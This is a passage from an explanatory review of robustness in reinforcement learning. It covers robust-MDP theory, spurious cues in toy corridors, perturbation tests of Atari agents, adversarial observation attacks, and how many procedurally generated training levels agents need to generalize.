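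The new limit cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The agent earns 1 point per step in a good state and nothing in a bad state. It stays in the good state forever in the training environment, but in the test environment it moves to the bad state with probability ε_T/2 at each step and can never return.

### How feedback limits the damage

Most of the loss in that example occurs because the agent can never leave the bad state. If it instead recovers with probability one half at each step, in both environments, and still slips 1% of the time in the test, the loss at γ = 0.99 falls from about 50 points to 1.9. At γ = 0.9 the loss is 0.16. Lengthening the horizon from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 then raises the loss only from 1.6% to 1.9% of the possible return, compared with a rise from 8% to 50% without recovery.

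A policy can provide this kind of recovery through feedback. A gust that pushes a car 20 centimetres to one side counts as an error at that step, but if the policy observes the new position and steers back, the error does not accumulate. Steering commands fixed in advance would carry the error to the end of the street. Feedback does not help after a collision, and it may come too late if the car has entered a bend too fast. A long horizon is therefore dangerous mainly when mistakes are permanent or the policy has not learned to correct them.

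Feedback can also reveal which environment the agent is in. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 point, the other to a state worth nothing, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary chooses the good action beforehand and cannot change it. A policy that considers only the current state can do no better than toss a coin every time. With γ at 0.9, its worst-case return is about 2.4. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see what happens and take the good action from then on, which earns about 4.3 out of a possible 4.7.

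### The sample cost of robustness

Even where a robust policy exists, finding it may take more data. Theorists often study this with a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner requests. The sample complexity is the number of requests a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best achievable. Ordinary reinforcement learning with S states and A actions needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) requests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

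Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with the cost of robust learning for rectangular sets. They found that robustness can make learning cheaper or more expensive, depending on how the set measures distance from the nominal environment. If the set contains everything within a total variation distance σ, the adversary can move a share σ of the probability from any next states to any others. The cost is then

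SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/σ,

which never exceeds the ordinary cost. With σ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, it is about a tenth of it. One way to understand this is that an adversary who can send the agent to the worst state on a tenth of all steps makes the distant future matter less, so the learner can estimate it less precisely.

The result is different for the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squares of the relative changes in probability, weighted by the original probabilities. This measure allows large relative increases in the probability of rare events. At a radius of 1, the adversary can turn a one-in-1,000 event into roughly a one-in-31 event. Robust learning then needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is 100 times the ordinary number when γ is 0.99, probably because the worst case now depends on events that the learner rarely samples.

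Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, where they study a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the radius is small enough, robust learning needs the same order of samples as standard learning. For larger radii, they prove that the number of samples needed can grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest transition. At a very large radius, the adversary can make any possible transition certain to happen, and the learner has to observe every possible transition at least once.

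Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) replace the discounted return with the average reward per step over an unlimited time in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. They find that when perturbations are measured by total variation, robustness increases the number of samples needed only if the required accuracy is finer than about σH. Here σ is the size of the perturbation, and H measures how much the starting state affects the reward collected before the average settles down. If σ is 0.01 and H is 10, the threshold is about 0.1 points per step. For coarser requirements, a policy trained for the nominal environment is already robust enough, because the perturbation lowers the average reward by less than the allowed error.

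These formulas bear directly on the question of problem size. Ordinary and robust learning both cost more as the number of states and actions grows, but they grow in the same proportion, so the *relative* cost of robustness in the results of Shi and colleagues doesn't depend on S or A. It does depend on the horizon, and in opposite directions:

| Uncertainty set | Relative cost at γ = 0.9 | Relative cost at γ = 0.99 |
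|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 10 | 100 |

With a longer horizon, learning a robust policy takes relatively few samples under one definition of a perturbation and relatively many under the other. Needing few samples means only that the learner quickly gets close to the best worst-case return. That return may be poor, so the robustness gap can still be large.

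All four results assume that the learner can query any state, but an agent that learns by acting can only learn about states it reaches. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) describes a pair of environments in which the perturbation leads to a bad state that never occurs in training. No algorithm can learn what to do there, so every algorithm's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This "curse of support shift" formalizes the problem of a car that has never driven on ice. It cannot arise with chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler sets, because these exclude transitions that have zero probability in training. For those sets, *ORVIT* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns by acting and whose shortfall grows almost as slowly as possible with the numbers of episodes, states and actions.

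The clearest link between problem size and the difficulty of learning involves other agents. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that, in some games with a long enough horizon, the difficulty of learning robustly through interaction depends on the number of joint actions, which are combinations of one action per agent. The Tartu policies choose among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, so two such cars have 8,281 joint actions and 32 cars have about 5 × 10⁶². The proof concerns games constructed to be as hard as possible. Traffic may be far easier, since most cars on a street don't affect one another.

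Most of these formulas also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a street where positions and speeds vary continuously. A neural network does not learn about each state separately, so it can need far less data than the formulas predict. However, their guarantees no longer apply to it.

### Unseen variation as hidden information

So far, the adversary has chosen the environment. In practice, a test environment is more often simply new to the agent, like an unfamiliar game level or street. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this unfamiliarity makes the problem partially observable even when the agent observes the complete state.

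In one example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo. Each map contains all the necessary information, but the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read a new one.

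After training, many different environments are consistent with what the agent has experienced. Each test episode in effect draws one of them at random, with a probability that reflects the training evidence, and the agent does not know which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden part is what the agent does not know about its environment. If the probabilities are right, the policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected return in the test.

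That policy usually has to adapt during an episode. In another example, an agent must guess the type of clothing in a picture, losing 1 point for each wrong guess and continuing until it is right. For one new picture, the probabilities are 70% for a shirt, 20% for a coat and 10% for a dress. A policy trained in the ordinary way repeats "shirt" indefinitely, because its first guess was always correct in training. With γ at 0.99, it loses 30 points on average, while a policy that tries each label in turn loses 0.4. The best policy without memory guesses at random, with probabilities of 52%, 28% and 20%, and loses about 1.5. If γ falls to 0.9, the policy that repeats "shirt" loses only 3 points, while the loss from trying each label in turn hardly changes. Here too, a longer horizon does harm mainly when the policy does not correct its mistakes.

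Hidden variation does no harm if a single policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible. A driver who should stop at red lights in every town doesn't need to know which town it is. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in most of the possible environments can have an arbitrarily bad return in the others. They also show that adding randomness to a policy doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. Their method trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing. It did better than a standard algorithm on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tried.

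### How many combinations training would have to cover

Training on every possible environment would remove the uncertainty, but there can be too many to cover. Suppose streets differ in ten factors, such as road grip, rain, lane width and traffic density, and each factor has five possible values. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A training set of 80,000 scenes, as large as the one in *Comfort by Construction*, could contain at most about 0.8% of them.

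A faster simulator makes it practical to test only a few more factors in every combination, because each added factor multiplies the number of episodes by five. At 300,000 steps a second, the speed reported for PufferDrive 2.0, running one episode of 91 decisions for each combination of ten factors would take about 50 minutes. With twenty factors, it would take more than 900 years.

An agent can do without most of the combinations if the environment has the right structure and the agent's network makes use of it:

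- *Irrelevant factors.* If the colour of the buildings never affects the right action, a policy that ignores it needs to see only one colour. Each irrelevant factor divides the number of combinations by five.
- *Separate effects.* If rain adds a certain amount to the safe distance and a worn tyre adds another, whatever the other factors are, the agent has to learn a baseline and four differences for each factor. That makes 41 numbers for ten factors.
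- *Effects that involve pairs.* If rain matters more on worn tyres, but no effect involves more than two factors, there are 45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 cases.
- *Gradual effects.* If a little less grip always calls for slightly earlier braking, the agent can interpolate between the values it has seen.

If the right action in one combination has nothing to do with the right action in any other, experience of nine million combinations provides no information about the rest. Real streets surely have a lot of structure, but if several kinds of structure fit the training environments equally well, the reward does not indicate which one the network should use.

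### A toy example with a colour cue

An invented example shows how the choice of cue affects robustness. An agent stands in a corridor, and the goal is to its left or right with equal probability. It earns 1 point for going to the correct side and nothing otherwise. A sign points to the goal, but it is blurred, so the agent reads it correctly only 90% of the time. A lamp also shines red or blue. In training, red always means left and blue always means right. In the test, the colour matches the goal only half the time.

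The best policy in training follows the lamp, scoring 1.00 in training and 0.50 in the test. If the lamp's colour also matched only half the time in training, the lamp would be useless and the best policy would read the sign, scoring 0.90 in both settings. The greater variety in training would slightly lower nominal performance and eliminate the robustness gap.

A small amount of variation in training would not have stopped the best policy from following the lamp. If the lamp is right 95% of the time, it is still more reliable than the sign. It becomes less reliable than the sign only when it is right less than 90% of the time.

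Next, suppose that the lamp is right 85% of the time in training, so the agent ignores it. Suppose we then add a tone, high or low, that is also right 85% of the time in training and half the time in the test. Each cue is less reliable than the sign, but when the lamp and tone agree, they are more reliable than the sign. The best policy in training is therefore to follow the majority of the lamp, the tone and the sign. This policy scores 0.95 in training but only 0.70 in the test. Adding the second spurious cue has made the agent less robust, although both cues varied in training and neither would have done any harm alone.

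| Cues, and how often each is right in training | Best policy in training | Training score | Test score | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 90%, lamp 100% | Follow the lamp | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sign 90%, lamp 95% | Follow the lamp | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Sign 90%, lamp 85% | Follow the sign | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sign 90%, lamp 50% | Follow the sign | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sign 90%, lamp 85%, tone 85% | Majority vote | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
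| Two signs 90% each, lamp 95% | Majority vote | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The calculations assume that the cues make their errors independently, that the signs are as legible in the test as in training, and that training finds the best policy. A real network may instead rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn. Letting the agent turn round and try the other side might not help. If the lamp is always right in training, the agent never needs to turn round, so it has no reason to learn how.

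In the last row, the added cue is a second blurred sign, which remains reliable in the test. It raises the test score from 0.50 to 0.90 compared with the second row, whereas the tone lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70 compared with the third row. Each addition enlarges the observation by one cue, but the second sign makes the agent more robust and the tone makes it less robust. There can therefore be no general theorem that agents are more robust, or less robust, in environments with larger observations. The two-state example rules out a similar theorem about the horizon, because making the horizon ten times longer greatly increases the relative loss if the agent cannot recover but hardly changes it if the agent can. A theorem relating robustness to complexity would need further assumptions about which cues remain reliable and which mistakes the agent can undo, and those assumptions have to come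 from observing particular environments.

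## Perturbation tests in simple games and control tasks

Researchers can test trained agents for shortcuts by changing one feature of a familiar game or control task and measuring the score again.

### The Amidar study

*Amidar* is an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns points for covering each one for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. In the standard test set-up, nothing in the game is random. The player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent could score well by repeating one memorised sequence of moves.

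Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much more than this an agent had learned. They built a copy of the game that they could edit and trained an improved version of DQN on it until its score levelled off, after about 50 million actions. They sorted the situations in which an agent might find itself as follows:

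- *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. Ordinary evaluation covers only these.
- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy could reach from the same start, but that this agent doesn't reach.
- *Unreachable* states are those that no policy could reach in the training environment, although the rules of the game still apply to them. An example is a board on which a distant segment is already filled in before the first move.

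To produce off-policy states, the researchers let the agent take over a game that a person or another agent had begun, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. To produce unreachable states, they changed the board before the first move by removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a line segment, filling in one to four segments, or starting the player on a random free tile.

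Filling in segments and moving the start hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the agent had covered a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with slightly less to do.

A low score could simply mean that the altered board was harder, so Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of altered board. These agents reached 77% of the original agent's normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starts, so both kinds of board were playable. The agent trained with enemies missing reached only 14%, so a low score in that condition is weaker evidence against the original agent.

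DQN's network also estimates the return the agent will collect, and the researchers compared these estimates with the actual returns. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and roughly balanced. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated, so its estimates gave no warning of the failure. Activity in the network's last layer was more informative, because the states where the agent did worst were also the furthest from its training states by that measure.

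The most effective remedy was to begin every training episode with 50 random actions, which almost doubled the total reward in games that people had begun and in all five altered conditions. When one enemy was out of place, an agent trained this way did nearly as well as one trained specifically on that change. Making the network smaller helped less. Training longer raised the score in the ordinary game but slightly reduced it in altered ones.

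Training with random opening moves also helped when an enemy was removed or a segment was added, even though random openings produce neither change. This is a partial exception to Shah's rule of thumb that a model becomes robust only to features that varied in training. Random openings probably helped because they varied where the player was at a given time, so a memorised sequence of moves stopped working and the network had to make more use of the board. The benefit was limited, because scores had fallen so far that they remained low even when doubled.

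### Simplified Atari games

An agent may do badly on a harder version of a game because it learned a shortcut or just because the game is harder. Testing it on an easier version rules out the second explanation. If its score still falls, the agent must have relied on something other than the skills the game requires.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that creates modified versions of games by changing values in their memory as they run. Blüml and colleagues used it in 2025 to test six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent on 17 games. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play.

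*Pong* provides the clearest example of a shortcut. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the simplified version, the opponent stops moving after it returns a shot, which makes it easier to beat, while the ball behaves as before. Games are played to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, averaged 18 in the original game but −15 in the simplified version. The agent had apparently learned to place its paddle partly by watching the opponent's.

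Not every agent depended on this cue. IMPALA, an agent design for training on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

To confirm that the changes were simplifications, the researchers paid people to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The table compares some of the results. The "object planes" agent also uses PPO, but it receives a separate map of positions for each type of object instead of the ordinary screen.

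| Game and variation | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with object planes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 19 | 18 → 36 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 371 → 390 | 8 → 10 |
| *Kangaroo*, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
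| *Seaquest*, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,013 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 1,557 → 1,555 | 238 → 287 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Practice may explain part of the rise, since everyone played the variation last. The figures for individual games are also imprecise, because each game had only eight or nine players on average. But practice cannot explain why the agents' scores fell, and in *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* the difference between people and agents is very large.

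The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. It also gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and its score tables list 32. It had not been revised as of January 2026.

### Losing half the score and still beating people

Blüml and colleagues measure an agent's loss as a relative robustness gap, but first subtract the score of an agent that plays at random. If M is a score on the original game, R is the random score there, and M′ and R′ are the same scores on the variation, the performance change is

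[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

Measuring scores relative to random play avoids the problem that a scale's zero point is arbitrary. Random play in *Pong* scores −20.6. PPO's lead over it fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%, while IMPALA's fell from 29.6 to 26.6, a loss of 10%.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The raw scores also clearly show the loss in nine of them. In the tenth, *Bowling*, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but the score from random play rose from 63 to 90, so IMPALA fell further behind random play.

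IMPALA still scored above human level on average over the 15 variations, with a mean of about 10 on a scale where random play is 0 and the average person is 1. Most of that came from its scores of about 75 in *Star Gunner* and about 50 in *Space Invaders*. It outscored the human players in only 5 of the 15. An agent can therefore be far better than people on average and still fail completely in games that become easier for people.

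The human players were also beginners, and they averaged −15 in the original *Pong*. PPO's score fell to this beginner level on the simplified version. The result is striking because the agent had almost always won before the change, and because beginners improved when the opponent became slower.

### Different causes of failure

A score of zero can have different causes, and the variations probably exposed several different weaknesses. In *Pong*, a cue stopped being reliable. In *Seaquest*, the agent's submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. Without enemies, nearly all the remaining points come from rescues, so an agent that had only learned to shoot would score nothing, whatever cues it used to aim. *Kangaroo* may be similar, because an agent can score by punching monkeys, and the variation removes them. These agents lacked a skill that people picked up in half an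 hour, which is a different weakness from depending on an unreliable cue.

Neither explanation fits *Breakout* well. Turning the paddle and ball red does not change how the game works or what earns points, but the network received images unlike any in its training, much as the agents in lava world did when the lava moved. Recolouring *River Raid* had the same effect, reducing PPO's score from 16,186 to 368.

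It was also hard to predict one agent's failures from another's. Stopping the cars in *Freeway* makes the road easier to cross, but with all the cars stopped, PPO scored only 8, while IMPALA scored 35. With the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Giving an agent a description of the objects in the scene instead of a raw image might make it more robust. Blüml and colleagues tested six such agents, which coped much better with changes of colour. The agent with object planes scored 97 in the original *Boxing* and 96 after its character turned red, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1.

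The agents have this advantage partly because the software reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, so recolouring an object on the screen has little or no effect on what some of them receive. A robot or car would first have to find the objects in a camera image, and the program that does this could fail when the colours change.

Object descriptions did not help much with changes to the game itself. All six agents scored zero in *Kangaroo* without dangers and in *Seaquest* without enemies. Several had learned little or nothing in the original *Kangaroo*, though, and most had trained on only 40 million frames. In *Pong*, an agent that received a plain list of object positions did worse than ordinary PPO, falling from 19 to −20. Such a list includes the height of the opponent's paddle as a separate number, which may make the shortcut easier to learn. Four agents that received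 images or maps of the objects still won on average, scoring between 3 and 17.

### A second test of the Atari result

Altering a game's memory might create situations that no natural version of the game would contain. To address this, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*, so that researchers can change the rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 of the unmodified games, using three random seeds and 10 million steps per game, and tested it on a wider range of modifications. Performance fell on most of them. Simplifications and purely visual changes were enough to make agents fail on several games.

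The result supports the earlier one, though it comes from largely the same group and uses only one learning algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues also caution that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. Removing the enemies from *Seaquest* is arguably one such modification.

The rewritten games look and play like the originals, and agents learn them at a similar rate. But the researchers say that an agent trained on one version cannot play the other without further training, because of small differences in implementation or in random numbers.

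### Changing gravity, mass, forces and sensors

In control tasks like those in *Robust Gymnasium*, the agent applies forces to a physical system, for example to balance a pole or make a simulated robot walk. These tasks allow a different kind of test, in which a researcher gradually increases gravity or noise.

A simple balancing problem illustrates why the strength of the disturbance matters. A motor at the bottom of a one-metre pole tries to keep it upright. For a small lean of θ radians, the pole's angular acceleration is approximately

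θ″ = 9.8θ − u + f,

where 9.8θ is the effect of gravity, u is the motor's effort and f is any outside push. Suppose the policy sets u to 12θ plus a term that damps the motion. Since 12 is greater than 9.8, the motor overcomes gravity and the pole returns to upright.

If gravity rises by 10% or 20%, from 9.8 to 10.8 or 11.8 m/s², the pole stays up. If it rises by 25%, to 12.3 m/s², the pole falls. An agent that earns a point for every moment the pole is up would have no robustness gap at 20% and an almost total one at 25%. Testing at only one strength could therefore make the same policy look either perfectly robust or completely fragile.

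Making the pole heavier weakens the effect of the motor, and again a 20% increase is harmless but a 25% increase is not. The pole also falls when mass and gravity both increase by 12%. Tests that vary one factor at a time would miss this, because either increase alone is harmless at nearly twice that size.

Pushes and faulty sensors have more gradual effects. A steady push with f at 0.1 makes the pole lean by 2.6 degrees, or 4.7 degrees if gravity is also 10% stronger. A constant sensor error of 1 degree makes it lean by 5.5 degrees. Doubling the policy's factor from 12 to 24 would reduce all these effects and allow the pole to withstand more than twice normal gravity, but each random error in the sensor reading would make the motor jerk twice as hard. A policy can thus become more robust to changes in dynamics but less robust to sensor noise.

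Anyone can calculate where this policy fails because it is a formula with one main number, but a neural network's failure threshold isn't visible, so researchers have to find it by testing many perturbation strengths and combinations.

### Attacks on observations

Random noise is a mild test compared with noise chosen by an adversary. The difference is especially large for agents that receive images. A typical Atari agent receives four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, which is 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the network's preference for one action over another is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this for very small changes to the input.

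An attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level out of 255 will raise the pixels with negative weights and lower those with positive weights. Together these changes lower the preference by 28,224 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.1. If each pixel instead changes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.007. The attacker's shift is 168 times as large as the typical random one, although a person would hardly notice either change to the image.

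An attacker can work out which way to change each pixel by computing the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with each input. Wang and Liu review earlier refinements in which the attacker acts only at critical moments, steers the agent towards a chosen state, or uses one fixed pattern that works in every state. An attacker doesn't always need access to the network, because a pattern designed for one network may also work on another.

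Defences fall into a few broad types. One adds a penalty during training whenever an allowed error changes the policy's action probabilities. This keeps D small, which limits the loss under the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved. Another trains an adversary alongside the agent, so that the agent learns from increasingly harmful disturbances. A third tries to detect attacks as they happen.

### Robust training for a changed kitchen

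Protecting an agent against small observation errors does not necessarily help when the environment itself changes. Wang and Liu found this in *Overcooked*, where an extra onion on the counter is a real object, not a sensor error. They report that existing robust training methods may not suit such changes because they target other kinds of disturbance.

Their attack looks for the objects that would disrupt the agent most. Simulating every arrangement would take too long, so they record ordinary games and use gradients to estimate how much each added object would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. They discard changes that already occur often in ordinary play and combine the most harmful of the rest. The objects seldom block the agent's path, so it could usually carry on as before. The attack still greatly reduced the rewards of both an agent trained only with copies of itself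 and one trained with a varied group of partners. Training with varied partners evidently didn't provide enough protection against the added objects.

The obvious remedy is to continue training in the altered kitchens. But an agent that stands still there never serves any soup, so it gets no reward from which to learn. Wang and Liu therefore add an earlier stage, in which the network learns to imitate its own behaviour from the normal kitchen when it sees an altered one. It doesn't imitate this behaviour exactly, since the best action may have changed. The researchers soften the target probabilities with a *temperature* T:

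probability of action a = exp(z_a / T) / Σ exp(z_b / T),

where z_a is the network's raw score for action a and the sum covers all the actions. With three actions whose scores are 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the agent still prefers its old action but tries the others more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning then continues in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.

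This method made the agents much more robust and sometimes improved their performance in the normal kitchen, so robust training doesn't always reduce nominal performance. However, these gains could come partly from the extra training, and they apply to the kinds of change the researchers included.

### When robust training makes an agent less robust

Training against an adversary can also make an agent less robust to ordinary changes, because it alters which cues the agent uses. In the corridor from the toy example, the sign is right 90% of the time, and the lamp is right 85% of the time in training. An agent with ordinary training follows the sign and scores 0.90.

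An adversary that can alter a few pixels can reverse the small sign but cannot change the colour of the large lamp. Under attack, an agent that follows the sign scores 0 and one that follows the lamp scores 0.85, so worst-case training produces an agent that follows the lamp.

| | Normal training environment | Under attack | Lamp no longer matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: follow the sign | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
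| Adversarial training: follow the lamp | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained agent scores only 0.05 less than the ordinary one in the normal environment, but 0.40 less when the lamp stops matching the goal, even with no attacker present. Adversarial training has led it to rely on a cue that is hard to tamper with, but such a cue can still be a shortcut. How often this happens in practice depends on whether cues that resist small changes also remain reliable, which will differ between environments. Tests of a defence should therefore include natural changes as well as attacks.

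### What one fixed environment leaves unknown

Most of the agents in these experiments trained on a single version of their environment. The *Amidar* agents had one board, and each Atari agent had one version of its game. The objection to lava world applies here too, because training may not have discouraged these agents from using a shortcut.

The Atari training did include some randomness. In the PPO runs, for instance, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new one. This makes it hard to memorise a sequence of moves, the weakness that random openings reduced in *Amidar*, but it doesn't disturb the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle in *Pong*.

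The high failure rate may also overstate how often an ordinary change would defeat an agent, because researchers designed many of the variations to expose a suspected shortcut, and Wang and Liu searched for the most harmful objects. In *Space Invaders*, for example, PPO scored slightly higher than in the unmodified game when the shields were moved by one position instead of three.

These tests also do not show how robustness depends on complexity. *Kangaroo* is more complex than *Pong*, but the two games also differ in their shortcuts, their sources of reward and the changes that researchers made to them. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would have to vary the number of training versions while keeping the task the same, and separately make the task harder while keeping the variety of training the same.

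## Experiments that vary the complexity of the environment

In a game with computer-generated levels, a researcher can raise the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 while the rules, controls and reward stay the same. Task complexity is harder to vary alone, because a harder task usually differs from an easier one in several ways. The evidence on training diversity is therefore much better than that on task complexity.

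### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones. The agent starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles and moving enemies, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps, on either a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. They ran the experiment with two networks, a small one from early Atari research and a deeper one from IMPALA.

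| Training levels | Small network, training → new levels | Deeper network, training → new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% → 67% | 99% → 67% |
| 500 | 98% → 71% | 99% → 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% → 76% | 98% → 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% → 78% | 98% → 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% → 90% | 98% → 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks failed on a third of the new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network scored almost as well on new levels as on the training levels. The small network needed 16,000 levels to reach that point, and the difference shrank partly because its training score fell by 10 points.

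When the number of levels was fixed at 500, several standard methods for reducing overfitting helped, such as covering random patches of the image. Making the agent's actions partly random during training helped more than any of them. Random opening moves had a similar effect in *Amidar*.

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the *training* score. The researchers think the mixture of easy and hard levels acted as a curriculum. Greater diversity reduced nominal performance in the corridor with the misleading lamp, but these results show that it does not always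 do so.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which is close to how Atari agents train. An agent moved on to the next level only after completing the current one. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, though most became competent at the first several. Tests with the levels in random order showed that these agents had learned almost nothing general about the game.

### Harder games do not always need more levels

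The 2018 study included two other games, which allow a rough comparison of task complexity. CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels, with several coins scattered over platforms, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. In RandomMazes, the agent walks through a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells and sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. The table gives the smallest number of levels tested at which the relative gap was below 3%.

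| Game | Training steps | Levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 256 million | 4,000 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 2 billion | 6,400 |
| RandomMazes | 256 million | 64,000 |

CoinRun-Platforms is the hardest of the three environments to learn, and its agents were still improving after two billion steps. Yet they needed only slightly more levels than the CoinRun agents, while agents in the mazes, which contain only walls and a goal, needed ten times as many as those in CoinRun-Platforms.

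One possible reason is that the levels of a platform game share many small pieces. A jump over a gap works the same way wherever the gap is, so an agent can practise most of what it needs on a few thousand levels. In a maze, the correct turn at a junction depends on the layout of the whole maze, and an agent with memory can learn the routes through thousands of mazes separately. If this is right, the number of levels an agent needs depends less on how hard the game is than on how much its levels have in common. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the CoinRun-Platforms agents trained for eight times as long and the CoinRun agents, unlike those in the other two games, had no memory.

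### Richer surroundings

A more complex environment can make an agent more robust. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow short instructions, such as to put a picture frame on a bed. In one experiment, the agents learned to pick up ten objects but learned to place only three of them on the bed. In the test, they had to place the other seven there.

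The researchers set this task on a 9-by-9 grid seen from above and in a simulated three-dimensional room seen from the agent's position. The network design, the instructions and the number of objects were the same in both.

| Setting | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
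| Three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The room is more complex than the grid, and finding an object takes about 20 decisions there, compared with about six on the grid. But the gap was smaller in the room, at 0.36 compared with 0.59 on the grid. Centring the grid on the agent reduced the gap to 0.33, so most of the difference came from the point of view. With the centred view, an object directly in front of the agent always appears in the same part of the image, so what the agent learns in one corner also applies in another. Restricting how much of the grid the agent could see did not produce the same benefit in control experiments. Each condition had only five agents, and on a simpler task with colours and shapes, the difference between grid and room was small enough to be due to chance.

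Hill and colleagues also varied the number of objects in training. In a room with two objects, the agent was told to find the one that was *not*, for example, a box. They then tested it on objects that had never appeared in a negative instruction.

| Objects in negative instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

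Agents trained on six objects did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, and tended to go to the object they should have avoided. The researchers suspect that these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects.

These results make failure in a simple environment weaker evidence that an agent will fail in a complex one. An agent's failure on a bare grid may be partly due to the grid itself, for example because the agent sees everything from a fixed position.

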